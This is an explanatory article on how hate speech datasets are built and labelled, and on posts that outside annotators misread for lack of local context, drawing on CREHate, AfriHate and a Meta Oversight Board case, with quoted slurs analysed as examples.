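# Hate speech datasets and posts that only local readers can interpret

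## How hate speech datasets are made and labelled

A hate speech dataset is a collection of posts (short texts from social media or comment sections) that people called annotators have labelled, usually as "hate" or "non-hate". Researchers use these datasets to train software to detect hateful posts and to check how often the software gets them right. Both uses depend on the annotators having understood the posts, but an annotator from another country is unlikely to understand some of them.

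Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked annotators in five English-speaking countries to label a comment from a South African discussion that reads, in full, "Wow. Rainbow turned completely black". The majority in South Africa labelled it hate, while the majority in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States labelled it non-hate. The labels come without reasons, but the difference probably comes from the phrase "rainbow nation", which Archbishop Desmond Tutu coined to describe South Africa after apartheid as a country for people of every colour. A reader with that phrase in mind can take the comment as a sneer at black people for taking over what was supposed to belong to everyone, rather than as a remark about a colour.

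### Hate speech and offensive speech

International law has no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations web page *Understanding hate speech* gives two definitions. In the everyday sense, hate speech is offensive discourse that targets people for inherent characteristics such as race, religion or gender, and "that may threaten social peace". The formal UN definition omits the condition about peace and covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are.

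Lee and colleagues gave their annotators a version of the everyday definition. In the everyday definition, the phrase about social peace describes the speech, but in theirs it describes the characteristics ("any other factors that may threaten social peace"), which is hard to apply literally. Annotators presumably relied on the core idea, an attack on people for a group characteristic. Other dataset builders leave even more to the annotator. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that the builders of 23 reported no definition.

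Offensive speech, such as swearing at a bad driver, is rude, profane or insulting but doesn't attack people for a characteristic such as ethnicity. Demanding the expulsion of the driver's ethnic group would be hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to sort 540,000 tweets into hate, offensive and neutral in their audit of Twitter, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

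Early detection research often did not distinguish hate speech from offensive language. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) separated the two in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They took about 25,000 tweets containing words from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and had at least three people label each tweet. The majority label was hate speech for 5% of the tweets and offensive but not hateful for 76%. Annotators tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive, although the written definition made no such distinction.

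### From keyword search to classifier

Hateful posts are rare. They made up an average of 0.29% of posts across eight languages in random samples that Tonneau and colleagues drew from one day of public tweets in September 2022. At that rate, a team would have to read about 345,000 random posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. Most teams instead search for posts containing keywords, and Wang and colleagues counted 73 datasets built this way. Others collect posts from pages that attract abuse or from users known for posting it.

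A keyword list determines which kinds of hate can enter the dataset. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, point out that annotators never see hateful posts with none of the listed words, but do see harmless posts that contain one. Hatebase, for example, included "bird" and "charlie". The omissions matter more for posts that depend on local knowledge, because whoever writes the list has to know the country's insults, and the rainbow comment contains no insult to search for.

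Rahman and colleagues tried an alternative to the list called pooling. They trained several classifiers (programs that sort posts into categories) on five earlier datasets and used them to score a large random sample of tweets. Annotators then labelled a random selection of the tweets that at least one classifier had scored above a threshold, and found 14.1% of them hateful. However, classifiers trained on earlier datasets will favour posts that resemble the hate in those datasets. Active learning avoids this dependence. A classifier starts from a few labelled examples, selects the posts that people should label next, and learns from each new batch. In a retrospective test on the pooled tweets, active learning found around 80% of the hateful ones at half the cost, and it could work for a country or language that has no earlier dataset.

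Dataset builders then clean the posts, mostly by removing material. Lee and colleagues replaced usernames and web addresses with placeholders. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, filtered replies, retweets and links out of the Twitter posts in their Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Protecting privacy and avoiding duplicates are good reasons for such steps, but readers sometimes need a link or a name to tell what a post is about. In the 2026 Twitter audit, too, annotators saw only the text.

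The builders then need annotators. Many recruit them through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do small tasks for pay. Others choose a few people by hand and train them. Wang and colleagues found no information about annotators' demographics for 78 of the 135 datasets, and found nationality or something similar for only 18. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 datasets in eight languages. None of the English datasets came with the geographical origin of both its posts and its annotators. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets did, and the origins at least partly matched. When this information is missing, mismatches between posts and annotators can go unnoticed. For example, 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled a set of English tweets published by Founta and colleagues in 2018 were from Venezuela.

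The annotators read the definition, usually with some examples, and label the posts. To catch people who click without reading, dataset builders mix in posts with known answers. In the Twitter audit, each batch of 2,500 tweets contained four of these, and an annotator who missed any of them had to redo the batch. Such checks are much worse at catching annotators who read carefully but don't understand a post, because a fair check needs an answer that any attentive reader would give. Lee and colleagues took their hidden check posts from those on which annotators in all five countries had already agreed, and these presumably need little local knowledge.

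Several annotators normally label each post, and the dataset's builders have to combine their labels into one. The most common method is a simple majority vote, which Wang and colleagues found in 48 datasets. Builders brought in additional annotators in 27 datasets, held meetings to resolve disagreements in eight, and discarded the disputed posts in nine.

Finally, researchers train a classifier on some of the labelled posts, adjusting it until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. They then test it by counting how often its output matches the labels on the remaining posts. A large language model can skip this training and classify posts zero-shot, from an instruction with no labelled examples. Tonneau and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 this way. The test still requires labelled posts, and the majority label still counts as the right answer.

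### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Suppose five annotators label ten posts, A to J. Five people form ten pairs, so for each post we can count how many pairs agreed on the label.

| Post | Votes for hate | Votes for non-hate | Pairs that agree | Majority label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 10 | hate |
| B | 4 | 1 | 6 | hate |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | hate |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | non-hate |
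| E | 1 | 4 | 6 | non-hate |
| F to J | 0 each | 5 each | 10 each | non-hate |

Percentage agreement is 80%, because 80 of the 100 pairs match. Some of that is luck. Hate received 15 of the 50 votes, or 30%, and two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

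A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Cohen's kappa measures the same thing for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and is 0.53 here. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, which suits crowdsourcing, where few workers label every post. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, warns that the usual names for ranges of kappa ("moderate", "substantial") rest on thresholds that not everyone accepts.

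The correction for chance agreement lowers scores most when one label is rare. SBIC's annotators agreed 94% of the time both on whether a post was lewd and on whether its writer might belong to the group it targeted, but alpha was 0.62 for the first question and 0.17 for the second. Sap and colleagues attributed the low figure to the subtlety of the second question and the scarcity of "yes" answers, about 5%. A percentage from one dataset therefore can't be compared with a kappa from another. For hate itself, moderate values are normal even among trained native speakers. Fleiss' kappa in the 2026 Twitter audit was 0.50.

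F1 measures a classifier against the final labels. Say that a classifier flags posts A, B, D and E as hate. Two of its four flags are right, so its precision is 0.50. It has found two of the three posts whose majority label is hate, so its recall is 0.67. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

The classifier has labelled seven of the ten posts correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would also get seven right, but its F1 for hate would be 0. An average over all the labels can also hide poor performance on hate. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision for hate was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51.

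Suppose post D contains a local reference, and only the two annotators who voted for hate recognised it. The majority label is still non-hate, and the classifier's precision falls because it flagged the post. If the builders had recruited five people who all missed the reference, the vote on D would have been unanimous and kappa would have risen from 0.52 to 0.64, making the dataset look more reliable even though no annotator understood the post.

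### CREHate and the datasets before it

Lee and colleagues built CREHate, a dataset for comparing how people in different English-speaking countries label the same posts. They first looked at seven earlier English datasets labelled through crowdsourcing: SBIC, MLMA, OLID, HateXplain, ImplicitHateCorpus, and those of Davidson and colleagues and Founta and colleagues. The sources include Gab and Stormfront, sites with white-supremacist communities.

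| Dataset | Source of posts | Country of posts | Country of annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | probably mostly US | not recorded |
| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | probably mostly US | not recorded |
| MLMA | Twitter | probably mostly US | not recorded |
| OLID | Twitter | probably mostly US | not recorded |
| HateXplain | Twitter, Gab | probably mostly US | not recorded |
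| ImplicitHateCorpus | Twitter | US | not recorded |
| SBIC | Twitter, Reddit, Gab, Stormfront | probably mostly US | US, Canada |
| CREHate | Twitter, Reddit, Gab, Stormfront, YouTube | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, probably US | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, US |

Posts in English hate speech datasets probably come mostly from the United States, judging by who uses the platforms. A 2024 survey by Tonneau and colleagues supports this inference. It used location tags and user profiles to link about 50,000 tweets from English datasets to the poster's country, and most posters were in the United States or Britain. India, Nigeria and Pakistan each accounted for a far smaller share of the posters than of the world's English speakers. The exact proportions are uncertain because the traceable tweets were only 8% of all posts in the English datasets surveyed.

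CREHate has 1,580 posts. Of these, 980 come from SBIC, whose builders say openly that they viewed bias through a US lens. Lee and colleagues spread this sample over different kinds of target group, with about two hateful posts for each non-hateful one, and collected new labels for all of it. (SBIC's annotators had answered a broader question, whether a post could be offensive to anyone.)

The other 600 posts are comments from 2020 or later, 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. People who had spent most of their lives in each country named the groups that attract hate there and the words used against them, giving at least 20 keywords per country. The team used these keywords to gather comments from local Reddit forums and the YouTube channels of news organisations. For each country, two local annotators then labelled a trial set of 300 comments, and the team kept 50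 that neither had called hate, 50 that only one had, and 50 that both had. Because the team chose a third of these posts from those the annotators had disagreed on, CREHate is useful for studying disagreement but is a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary posts.

Five annotators from each of the five countries labelled every post as hate or non-hate. They could also answer "I don't know", but those answers did not count towards the five votes per country. All annotators were nationals and residents of their country and had lived mostly there, so they were local annotators for its posts and outside annotators for the rest. The majority vote in each country became that country's label for the post. The five country labels are the same for 56.2% of the posts.

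Each country label is decided by the votes of five crowdworkers, and the national groups differed in more than nationality. About 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. The team also had to recruit from different platforms, using Prolific for Australia, Britain and South Africa, Mechanical Turk for the United States, and Tictag for Singapore. Agreement within countries was not especially high, with alpha ranging from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Many country labels must therefore rest on split votes, and replacing one annotator could have reversed a three-to-two result.

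## What makes a post incomplete

A post is incomplete for a particular reader if its text, combined with what that reader already knows, doesn't settle who or what the post is about, what the writer is claiming, or whether the writer is serious. Every annotator who labelled the rainbow comment saw the same five words. Those words are probably enough for a reader who knows the phrase "rainbow nation", but a reader who doesn't know it is missing something. Two people who both understand a post can still disagree about whether it is hateful.

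On this definition, nobody can tell whether a post is complete from the text alone. A post can even become incomplete for the same reader over time. Someone who understood an allusion to a scandal the week it was in the news may be baffled by it five years later.

Readers don't always notice that they are missing something. The rainbow comment makes reasonable sense as a remark about a colour, so an outside annotator has little reason to hesitate. CREHate has some evidence that people say so when they do notice. On its 150 South African comments, an average of 14.0% of Australian answers and 12.5% of British answers were "I don't know", compared with 4.3% of South African ones. But the American figure was even lower, at 3.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that their American annotators, all highly experienced crowdworkers, may have avoided the option. Annotators who confidently misread a comment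 would also have had no reason to choose it.

Studying incompleteness also requires information about the readers, which most datasets lack. Wang and colleagues found that only seven of 135 datasets reported whether annotators had experience with the subject matter, social media or online abuse.

### Why annotators disagree

Most of the evidence on incomplete posts comes from studies of disagreement between annotators, because disputed labels are much easier to find than gaps in an annotator's knowledge. In *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) developed a taxonomy of reasons for disagreement and applied it to English tweets about covid-19, US presidential elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowdworkers had already labelled each tweet as offensive or not offensive. A linguist then chose the most probable reason for disagreement for each of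 2,574 tweets on which the crowdworkers had split four to one or three to two.

| Main reason | Subtypes | Tweets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjectivity | personal bias, swearing, threatening | 1,699 | 66.0% |
| Ambiguity | analogy, false assertion, rhetorical question, sarcasm, word play, reported speech | 503 | 19.5% |
| Missing information | ungrammatical, no context, not complete | 360 | 14.0% |
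| Sloppy annotation | noise | 12 | 0.5% |

Sloppy annotation means careless labeling, such as marking a tweet about art as offensive. Ambiguity means the text has several possible interpretations, usually because of figurative language. Subjectivity covers differences in annotators' identities, beliefs and backgrounds. For example, one person may take a swear word as an insult and another may barely notice it.

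Missing information is the category closest to incompleteness, and it has three subtypes:

- "Ungrammatical" posts contain slang, a non-standard variety of the language, a mixture of languages, or typing errors that get in the way of understanding.
- "No context" applies to posts with links, references to other users, or words such as "this" and "them" that point to something outside the text.
- "Not complete" is for posts that lack information in some other way. The typical case is a single message from a longer thread. In one example, the writer announces "a farce in three parts:" and the text stops there.

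Only seven of the 204 missing-information tweets in Sandri and colleagues' test set were "not complete", while 183 were "no context" and 14 were "ungrammatical". The choice of topics may partly explain why so few were "not complete". All three topics had been in the news around the world, so annotators were less likely to fail to understand a local reference.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, note that this taxonomy classifies texts and relies on them to infer anything about the annotator. "Personal bias" is the clearest case, because the linguist didn't know who the annotators were and inferred bias when a tweet was about a divisive topic or contained a word such as "racist" or "liar". Xu and Jurgens instead sort the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and stress that these interact. Incompleteness is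 one such interaction, because a missing fact makes a post harder to interpret only for readers who don't already know it.

### The two meanings of "not complete"

Lee and colleagues used the same taxonomy to investigate why annotators from different countries disagreed in CREHate. They attribute its definitions to Sandri and colleagues, but their entry for "not complete" has an added sentence that extends the subtype to posts that require "additional cultural common-sense knowledge".

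A post can be called incomplete for two different reasons. A post taken out of its thread lacks conversational context, meaning whatever surrounded it when it was published, such as earlier comments, an article or a video. Other posts depend on background knowledge, meaning facts about a country's history, politics, groups, words and news that the writer assumed readers had.

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for the other. Conversational context appeared next to the post, so a dataset builder could have saved it (a later section covers experiments that restore it). Background knowledge may not have appeared on the page at all, because people rarely explain what they all know. An outside annotator could read an entire South African thread without learning what the rainbow stands for. Recruiting a local annotator solves that problem, but even a lifelong Johannesburg resident can't tell from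 the text alone which video a comment was about.

The CREHate team also widened two subtypes. "Ungrammatical" now included the colloquial English of Singapore and South Africa, and "analogy", a subtype of ambiguity, now included comparisons that only certain cultural groups would understand. Posts that require local knowledge could therefore fall under several labels, so no single count in CREHate covers them all.

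### The comment about the ANC

Lee and colleagues illustrate "not complete" with a comment from a South African Reddit forum. It begins "You think the ANC would have sympathy with not wanting to be caledon a ...". "Caledon" is almost certainly a slip for "called", though it is also a town in the Western Cape. From the text alone, a reader can work out that some organisation doesn't want to be called terrorist and that somebody might expect the ANC to sympathise, but not why anyone would expect that.

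The African National Congress (ANC) is the party of Nelson Mandela, and it came to power when apartheid ended in 1994. The apartheid government had banned it in 1960, and its armed wing, uMkhonto we Sizwe, later carried out sabotage and bombings. The government called the ANC a terrorist organisation, as did some foreign governments. The United States kept Mandela and other members on a terrorism watch list until 2008. A reader who knows this history can see why the ANC in particular might sympathise with an organisation that objects to the word "terrorist".

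But even that reader doesn't know which organisation the writer had in mind. It could be the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical left-wing South African party that other commenters in CREHate call terrorist. It could also be a foreign group such as Hamas, which another commenter likens to the ANC of the old days. The reader couldn't settle this by knowing more South African history, but might by seeing the title of the thread.

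The opening words are also ambiguous. If "You think" is a slip for "You'd think", the writer is reproaching the ANC for forgetting its past. If the writer meant it literally, the remark is aimed at another commenter, who has just said that the ANC would sympathise. With a possible typing error, a "you" with no clear referent, an unnamed organisation and an allusion to history, the comment fits all three subtypes of missing information.

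Most annotators in Singapore labelled the comment hate, while most in each of the other four countries, including South Africa, labelled it non-hate. Non-hate is easier to defend on most readings of the comment, because CREHate's definition is about attacks on people for inherent characteristics, and belonging to a political party is not obviously one. This would be less clear if the unnamed organisation stood for a religious or ethnic group. A reader could therefore choose a sensible label without understanding the comment. We also can't tell from the label why most annotators in Singapore chose hate. They may not have known about the ANC's past, or may simply have reacted to the word "terrorist".

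### Ambiguity, sarcasm and implicit hate

A post is incomplete for a reader if the missing context would make its meaning clear to them. An ambiguous post has more than one reasonable interpretation even for a reader who has seen the whole conversation and knows the country well. The thread would probably identify the organisation in the ANC comment, but it might not settle what the writer meant by "You think".

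Sandri and colleagues use "ambiguity" more loosely, for many figures of speech that are clear to anyone with the right facts. One of their examples is a tweet joking that George Floyd had "cured Covid-19 and opened up the economy". A police officer in Minneapolis killed Floyd in May 2020, and huge protests followed while many places still had restrictions on gatherings. A reader needs those facts to take the tweet as mockery of people who seemed to stop worrying about the virus once the protests began, rather than as a bizarre falsehood. Sandri and colleagues classify the tweet as a false assertion, under ambiguity, but they write that annotators disagree about such statements mainly because understanding them requires knowledge of the world.

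Sarcasm is a way of saying something, whereas incompleteness concerns what a reader needs to understand it. Some sarcasm takes very little to understand. When somebody asks who knew that a side effect of covid would be "gross incompetence", the sarcasm is obvious even to a reader who can't tell whose incompetence it was. But because writing has no tone of voice, the reader often has to know the facts to see that the writer can't mean the words literally.

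Two comments in CREHate could each reasonably have been labeled both sarcasm and "not complete". A British commenter asks whether gays have cards and whether the cards are sparkly. A Singaporean commenter asks whether the repeal of 377A means that husbands now go to church for sex with other men. (Section 377A of Singapore's penal code made sex between men a crime.) Both questions are mocking, and both seem to be replies to somebody. Lee and colleagues coded the British comment as sarcasm and the Singaporean one as "not complete". The second decision is understandable because the comment refers to a law, but a reader of the British comment also has to know the expression "gay card" and would probably want to see the comment before it.

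Implicit hate is hate expressed without an openly hateful statement, for example through a joke or an insinuation. An implicitly hateful post can be complete for almost everyone. One post in CREHate makes light of the Holocaust by adapting the notice in film credits that no animals were harmed. People in all five countries generally have the background knowledge it relies on, and all five country labels for it are hate. An openly hateful post, however, is incomplete for a reader who has never come across the slur in it.

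A post can also be hard to annotate without being incomplete. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, draws on earlier research to identify two things that make annotation harder: having to distinguish hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy, and bias that a writer implies without stating it. An annotator who knows a country's immigration debate well can still struggle with both.

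### What dataset building removes

Some posts gave their original readers all the context they needed but lost part of it when they were added to a dataset. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and recruited native speakers familiar with the local culture to label them, on the grounds that interpreting hate depends on political and socio-cultural context. When cleaning the tweets, they deleted web addresses, duplicates, retweets and tweets of fewer than three words, put text in the Latin alphabet into lower case, and replaced the names of mentioned users with "@user".

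Deleting the shortest tweets presumably helped, since many of them would have made no sense alone. The other steps removed information from the tweets that remained. Lowercasing, for instance, makes a party's initials look like an ordinary word. One of AfriHate's examples is a tweet in Nigerian Pidgin to three users whose names are masked. The writer asks, "Now that he is dead, do you have your Biafra?", and adds an insult. A Nigerian annotator would know that Biafra was the mainly Igbo state that tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967, and that some people still want it. But the cleaned text doesn't identify the dead man or the three people addressed. AfriHate labels the tweet abusive rather than hateful, but the label could depend on whether the writer was sneering at three particular activists or at Igbos in general.

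This is the reverse of an outside annotator's difficulty with the rainbow comment. Native speakers have the background knowledge, but the conversation has gone.

Whether a post is hate speech can also depend on who wrote it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on evaluating models on subjective tasks, gives the example of a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the targeted group have taken up for themselves. A dataset of only texts and labels doesn't show who wrote each post, even if its builders keep every name mentioned in the posts.

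The CREHate team found YouTube comments about a particular group by searching for the name of a news organisation together with the name of the group, as in "BBC news pakistani". A video found this way could easily make clear which group a commenter meant by "they", but the annotators didn't see the video. Their screen showed the definition of hate speech, one comment with usernames and links masked, and the answer options.

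Some of the resulting comments respond to text that is not in the dataset. One South African commenter answers a missing question with "I said yes, because" and then insults an unnamed person. Another asks who the "terrorist" in the missing title is. In all five countries, most annotators labelled both comments non-hate, although no annotator had seen the question or the title.

Missing context may also make offensive posts harder for software to detect. Sandri and colleagues tested a classifier on tweets from each subtype of disagreement. On the "no context" tweets, its F1 was 0.77 for the label "not offensive" but only 0.44 for "offensive". The training data probably explains part of that difference, since the classifier did worse on offensive tweets in most subtypes and such datasets usually contain fewer offensive tweets than inoffensive ones.

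### Counting the incomplete posts

The five country labels differed on 692 of CREHate's posts. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled 400 of these, 200 from the SBIC part of the dataset and 50 from each of the four sets of local comments. Two of the authors discussed how to apply the taxonomy and then coded the main reason for disagreement on every post. Their initial kappa was 0.556, similar to the 0.591 that Sandri and colleagues obtained when a second linguist coded 200 of their tweets. The two CREHate authors then discussed their differences until they agreed on every post.

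CREHate attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, 37.5% to subjectivity, and the remaining 18% or so to missing information and sloppy annotation. Sarcasm was the most common subtype, followed by personal bias, swearing and "not complete". Subjectivity had a much larger share in the earlier study by Sandri and colleagues, but they looked at why individuals disagreed about offensiveness. CREHate explained disagreements between national majorities about hate, and a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks.

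"Not complete" was more common among the local comments than among the posts from SBIC. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the local comments' subject matter, which requires more cultural knowledge. That is plausible, but the label also covers posts that are missing the conversation around them. The local posts are all comments written under a video or in a thread, whereas SBIC's Twitter posts exclude replies, so missing conversation could account for some of the difference. Coding it separately from missing cultural knowledge would show how much.

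The counts probably understate how often a disagreement involves missing knowledge, mainly because they include only one main reason for each post. About 40% of the tweets that Sandri and colleagues examined belonged to more than one category, but their totals include only the first. Subjectivity was the category most often paired with a second, which was usually missing information. The number of tweets with some information missing is therefore likely to be well above 360. Missing knowledge probably also plays a part in more of the disagreements over CREHate's sarcastic posts, since Lee and colleagues note that people from elsewhere may not recognise sarcasm about a specific culture.

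The coders could also overlook a gap for the same reason as an annotator. Everyone who wrote the CREHate paper worked at a university in South Korea or Britain. That doesn't tell us what the two coders knew about Singapore or South Africa, but they could only record that a post requires a fact if they knew the fact existed. Even when a reference is obvious, coders may explain the disagreement another way. One Australian comment accuses an Irish person of supporting the Provisional IRA and names two Australians the group killed. The coders put the disagreement down to personal bias, but an annotator in Singapore might never have heard of the Provisional IRA.

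Both teams coded only disputed posts, so neither count includes posts that everyone misunderstood in the same way. The counts could also be too high, because some of the "not complete" posts may need only their thread to be understood, and a coder could attribute a disagreement to missing knowledge when it really came from different standards.

Neither team asked the original annotators why they had chosen their labels. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, came closer. Its annotators answered several questions about each comment and later helped to classify their own disagreements on a small part of the data. One category was for disagreements that followed directly from an earlier one. The classification was still often difficult, because a disagreement about one question made little sense without the answers to the others. The ANC comment could easily produce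 a chain of disagreements. Two annotators who have different organisations in mind may also disagree about whom the writer is attacking, and then about whether the attack is hateful. A researcher who sees only the last disagreement could mistake it for a difference of opinion.

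## The kinds of local knowledge a post can require

Readers need to know a famous phrase to understand the rainbow comment and a party's past to understand the ANC comment. Other posts require knowing the name of a group, a regional sense of a word, or a particular place, law, war or picture. In each case a reader can judge the literal words first, then add the missing fact and see whether the judgement changes. The fact can make a post look more hateful or less hateful, or leave the judgement unchanged.

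### Names for groups

A British comment in CREHate calls somebody a "pikey" and says it is painfully ironic for such a person to call anyone uneducated. The word is a British slur for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. A reader who has never met it can tell that it is an insult, but might take it to mean something like "dropout". Knowing the meaning changes the comment from an offensive jibe about one person's schooling to hate speech that calls an ethnic group uneducated. The majorities in Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled it hate, and only Australia's label was non-hate. Some of the annotators outside Britain may have known the word, and others could have worked it out, because the irony only makes sense if pikeys are supposed to be ignorant.

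An Australian comment contains fewer clues for outsiders. The writer says, in garbled grammar, that special treatment is for "real abbos" only, and ends with the word "equality". Read literally, the comment is about a policy that favours somebody. "Abbo" is a slur for Aboriginal Australians, and "real" probably alludes to a long-running argument about who may claim to be Aboriginal. A reader who knows this sees that the writer is also sneering at people whose ancestry he or she doubts. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled the comment hate, while those in Singapore and the United States labelled it non-hate.

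A group's name can require local knowledge even when it isn't a slur. Lee and colleagues found local keywords in CREHate's comments, including "pinoy" in Singapore and "boer" in South Africa. Filipinos commonly call themselves "pinoy", and "boer" is Afrikaans for "farmer" and also a name for Afrikaners. An outside annotator who looks up either word will find a harmless definition.

Some Singaporeans use CECA, the initials of a trade agreement with India, as a disparaging name for Indian professionals working in Singapore. "CECA" is one of eleven target groups that Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, tracked in Singaporean comments from 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. He used a language model to identify 3,323 hateful comments in English, Chinese and Malay, and measured how much they differed by language using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship)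 to 1. The group under attack varied most by language (0.25), followed by the kind of threat the group supposedly posed (0.15) and the moral values that writers appealed to (0.08). If countries differ in the same way as these languages, an outside annotator will often recognise the complaint, such as foreigners taking jobs, without recognising whom it is about.

### Words that change meaning within a country

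A reader may need to know where a writer comes from to interpret a post. The word "aboki" means "friend" in Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria, but in the south it can be an insult, and southerners often use it for northerners in general. A Nigerian tweet that calls someone "aboki" could therefore be a greeting if the writer is from Kano, or an ethnic jibe if the writer is from Lagos.

When Muhammad and colleagues searched for hateful Hausa tweets for AfriHate, most of the tweets in a trial sample were neutral. They attributed this to keywords whose meaning depends on the region.

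Recruiting Nigerians isn't enough to interpret such a tweet. A majority label from five Nigerians could depend on how many of them were southerners. Even a group with people from both regions would need a clue about the writer, which could be in the rest of the tweet or in the writer's profile, but annotators usually don't see the profile.

### Parties and places

One South African commenter asks when people will recognise that the EFF is a terrorist organisation and not a political party. An American might take "EFF" to mean the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, until they reach the word "party". Here it means the Economic Freedom Fighters, who draw most of their support from black South Africans and campaign for the state to take land without compensation, much of it from white owners. A reader who knows this may suspect racial hostility behind the insult. But the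 comment attacks only the party, so non-hate is the more natural label under CREHate's definition, and most of the country labels were non-hate.

In a Ghanaian tweet from AfriHate, the writer passes on an insult that calls the Ewe members of the NDC animals. An outsider may not know that the NDC, or National Democratic Congress, is one of Ghana's two main parties and has long been strong in the Volta Region, where many Ewe people live. A reader who knows this can see that the insult targets a party and an ethnic group at once. AfriHate classifies the tweet as hate but records its target as politics, so a researcher looking for ethnic hate in the dataset could miss it.

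A place name can identify a group that a post never mentions. In one CREHate joke, the question is why "they" planted trees in Harlem, and the answer is free public transport. To understand it, a reader needs to know that Harlem, in New York, has long been a centre of black American life and that racists have often compared black people to monkeys. The joke depicts black residents swinging from tree to tree. The label from South Africa was non-hate, while the labels from the other four countries were hate.

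The comparison with monkeys is known almost everywhere, and many people who have never been to America know of Harlem. Far more outside annotators would probably fail to understand a joke about a housing estate in Singapore. Datasets made mostly of American posts may therefore make place names seem less of a problem than they are.

### Laws and recent events

A reader who doesn't recognise "377A" in the Singaporean comment sees only a bizarre suggestion that husbands go to church for sex with other men. Section 377A was Singapore's ban on sex between men. Parliament voted to repeal it in November 2022, and some Christian groups had spoken against the change.

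That background makes two readings plausible. The writer may be mocking gay men by implying that they will now have sex even in church, which would be hostile to them. Or the writer may be mocking the churches by exaggerating what they feared from the repeal, which comes close to defending gay men. An outsider could miss this ambiguity, and the preceding comment would probably help resolve it more than any further background fact.

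### Older conflicts

To a reader who doesn't know the history, the Nigerian Pidgin tweet about Biafra reads as a personal taunt that a man has died and the three people it addresses still don't have something they wanted. Biafra's attempt to secede ended in defeat in 1970, after a war and famine that killed perhaps a million people or more. A reader who knows this may take the taunt as contempt for a cause that many Igbo people died for, which brings it closer to ethnic hate.

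AfriHate labels the tweet abusive and gives it no target, because annotators recorded targets only for hateful posts. Limiting targets to hateful posts was reasonable for ordinary insults, which are often aimed at one person. But it means the dataset doesn't record whether the annotators saw a connection with the Igbo.

In the Australian comment about the Provisional IRA, the writer tells an Irish person, "you support your pals", and calls those pals murderers. A reader who has never heard of the IRA or the two victims named in the comment could take this as a wild generalisation about the Irish. In 1990, IRA gunmen in the Dutch town of Roermond shot dead two Australian lawyers, Stephen Melrose and Nick Spanos, after mistaking them for British soldiers. A reader who knows this can see that the murders were real, but still has to judge whether the writer has assumed that someone supports the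 IRA because they are Irish.

### Images and symbols

In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page posted a two-minute video based on Disney's cartoon *The Pied Piper*. The rats in a city decide they want a "pure rat country" and start persecuting the people. A piper from the village of Čavoglave plays a tune, and the rats follow him, singing, to a tractor, which vanishes with them. Everyone else lives happily ever after. Somebody had changed the name at the city's entrance from Hamelin to Knin. A viewer without local knowledge would see a children's story and not know why there is a tractor in it.

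Knin is a Croatian city that was the centre of a breakaway Serb territory in the early 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, and most of its Serbs fled, some of them on tractors. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, explained that people can therefore use tractors to humiliate and threaten Serbs. Čavoglave is known as the birthplace of the singer in a band whose anti-Serb song celebrates the operation. The rats' own song is about Momčilo Dujić, a Serb warlord of the Second World War, according to the Board's *Public Comment Appendix for Knin Cartoon*.

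A viewer who knows these facts can see that the rats stand for the Serbs of Knin and the happy ending for their expulsion. The video never names them, but the Board called the references "unmistakable". It ruled that the video broke Facebook's rules on hate speech and on violence and incitement.

The video had received more than 380,000 views by then, and users had reported it 397 times. The Oversight Board was concerned that about 40 Croatian-speaking moderators had still judged it acceptable. Meta attributed its original decision to the reviewer's limited context. The Board concluded instead that the moderators had been looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. The Board's explanation seems more likely, because most Croatian-speaking moderators would know what happened in Knin, and comments on the video showed that viewers had made the connection. The Board recommended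 that Meta tell its reviewers that the policy also covers implicit references to a group, if people would reasonably understand them.

The case also shows how much a text-only dataset would lose. Meta translated the caption as "The Player from Čavoglave and the rats from Knin". An annotator who saw only the caption would have the two place names but would miss the tractor, the song and the ending.

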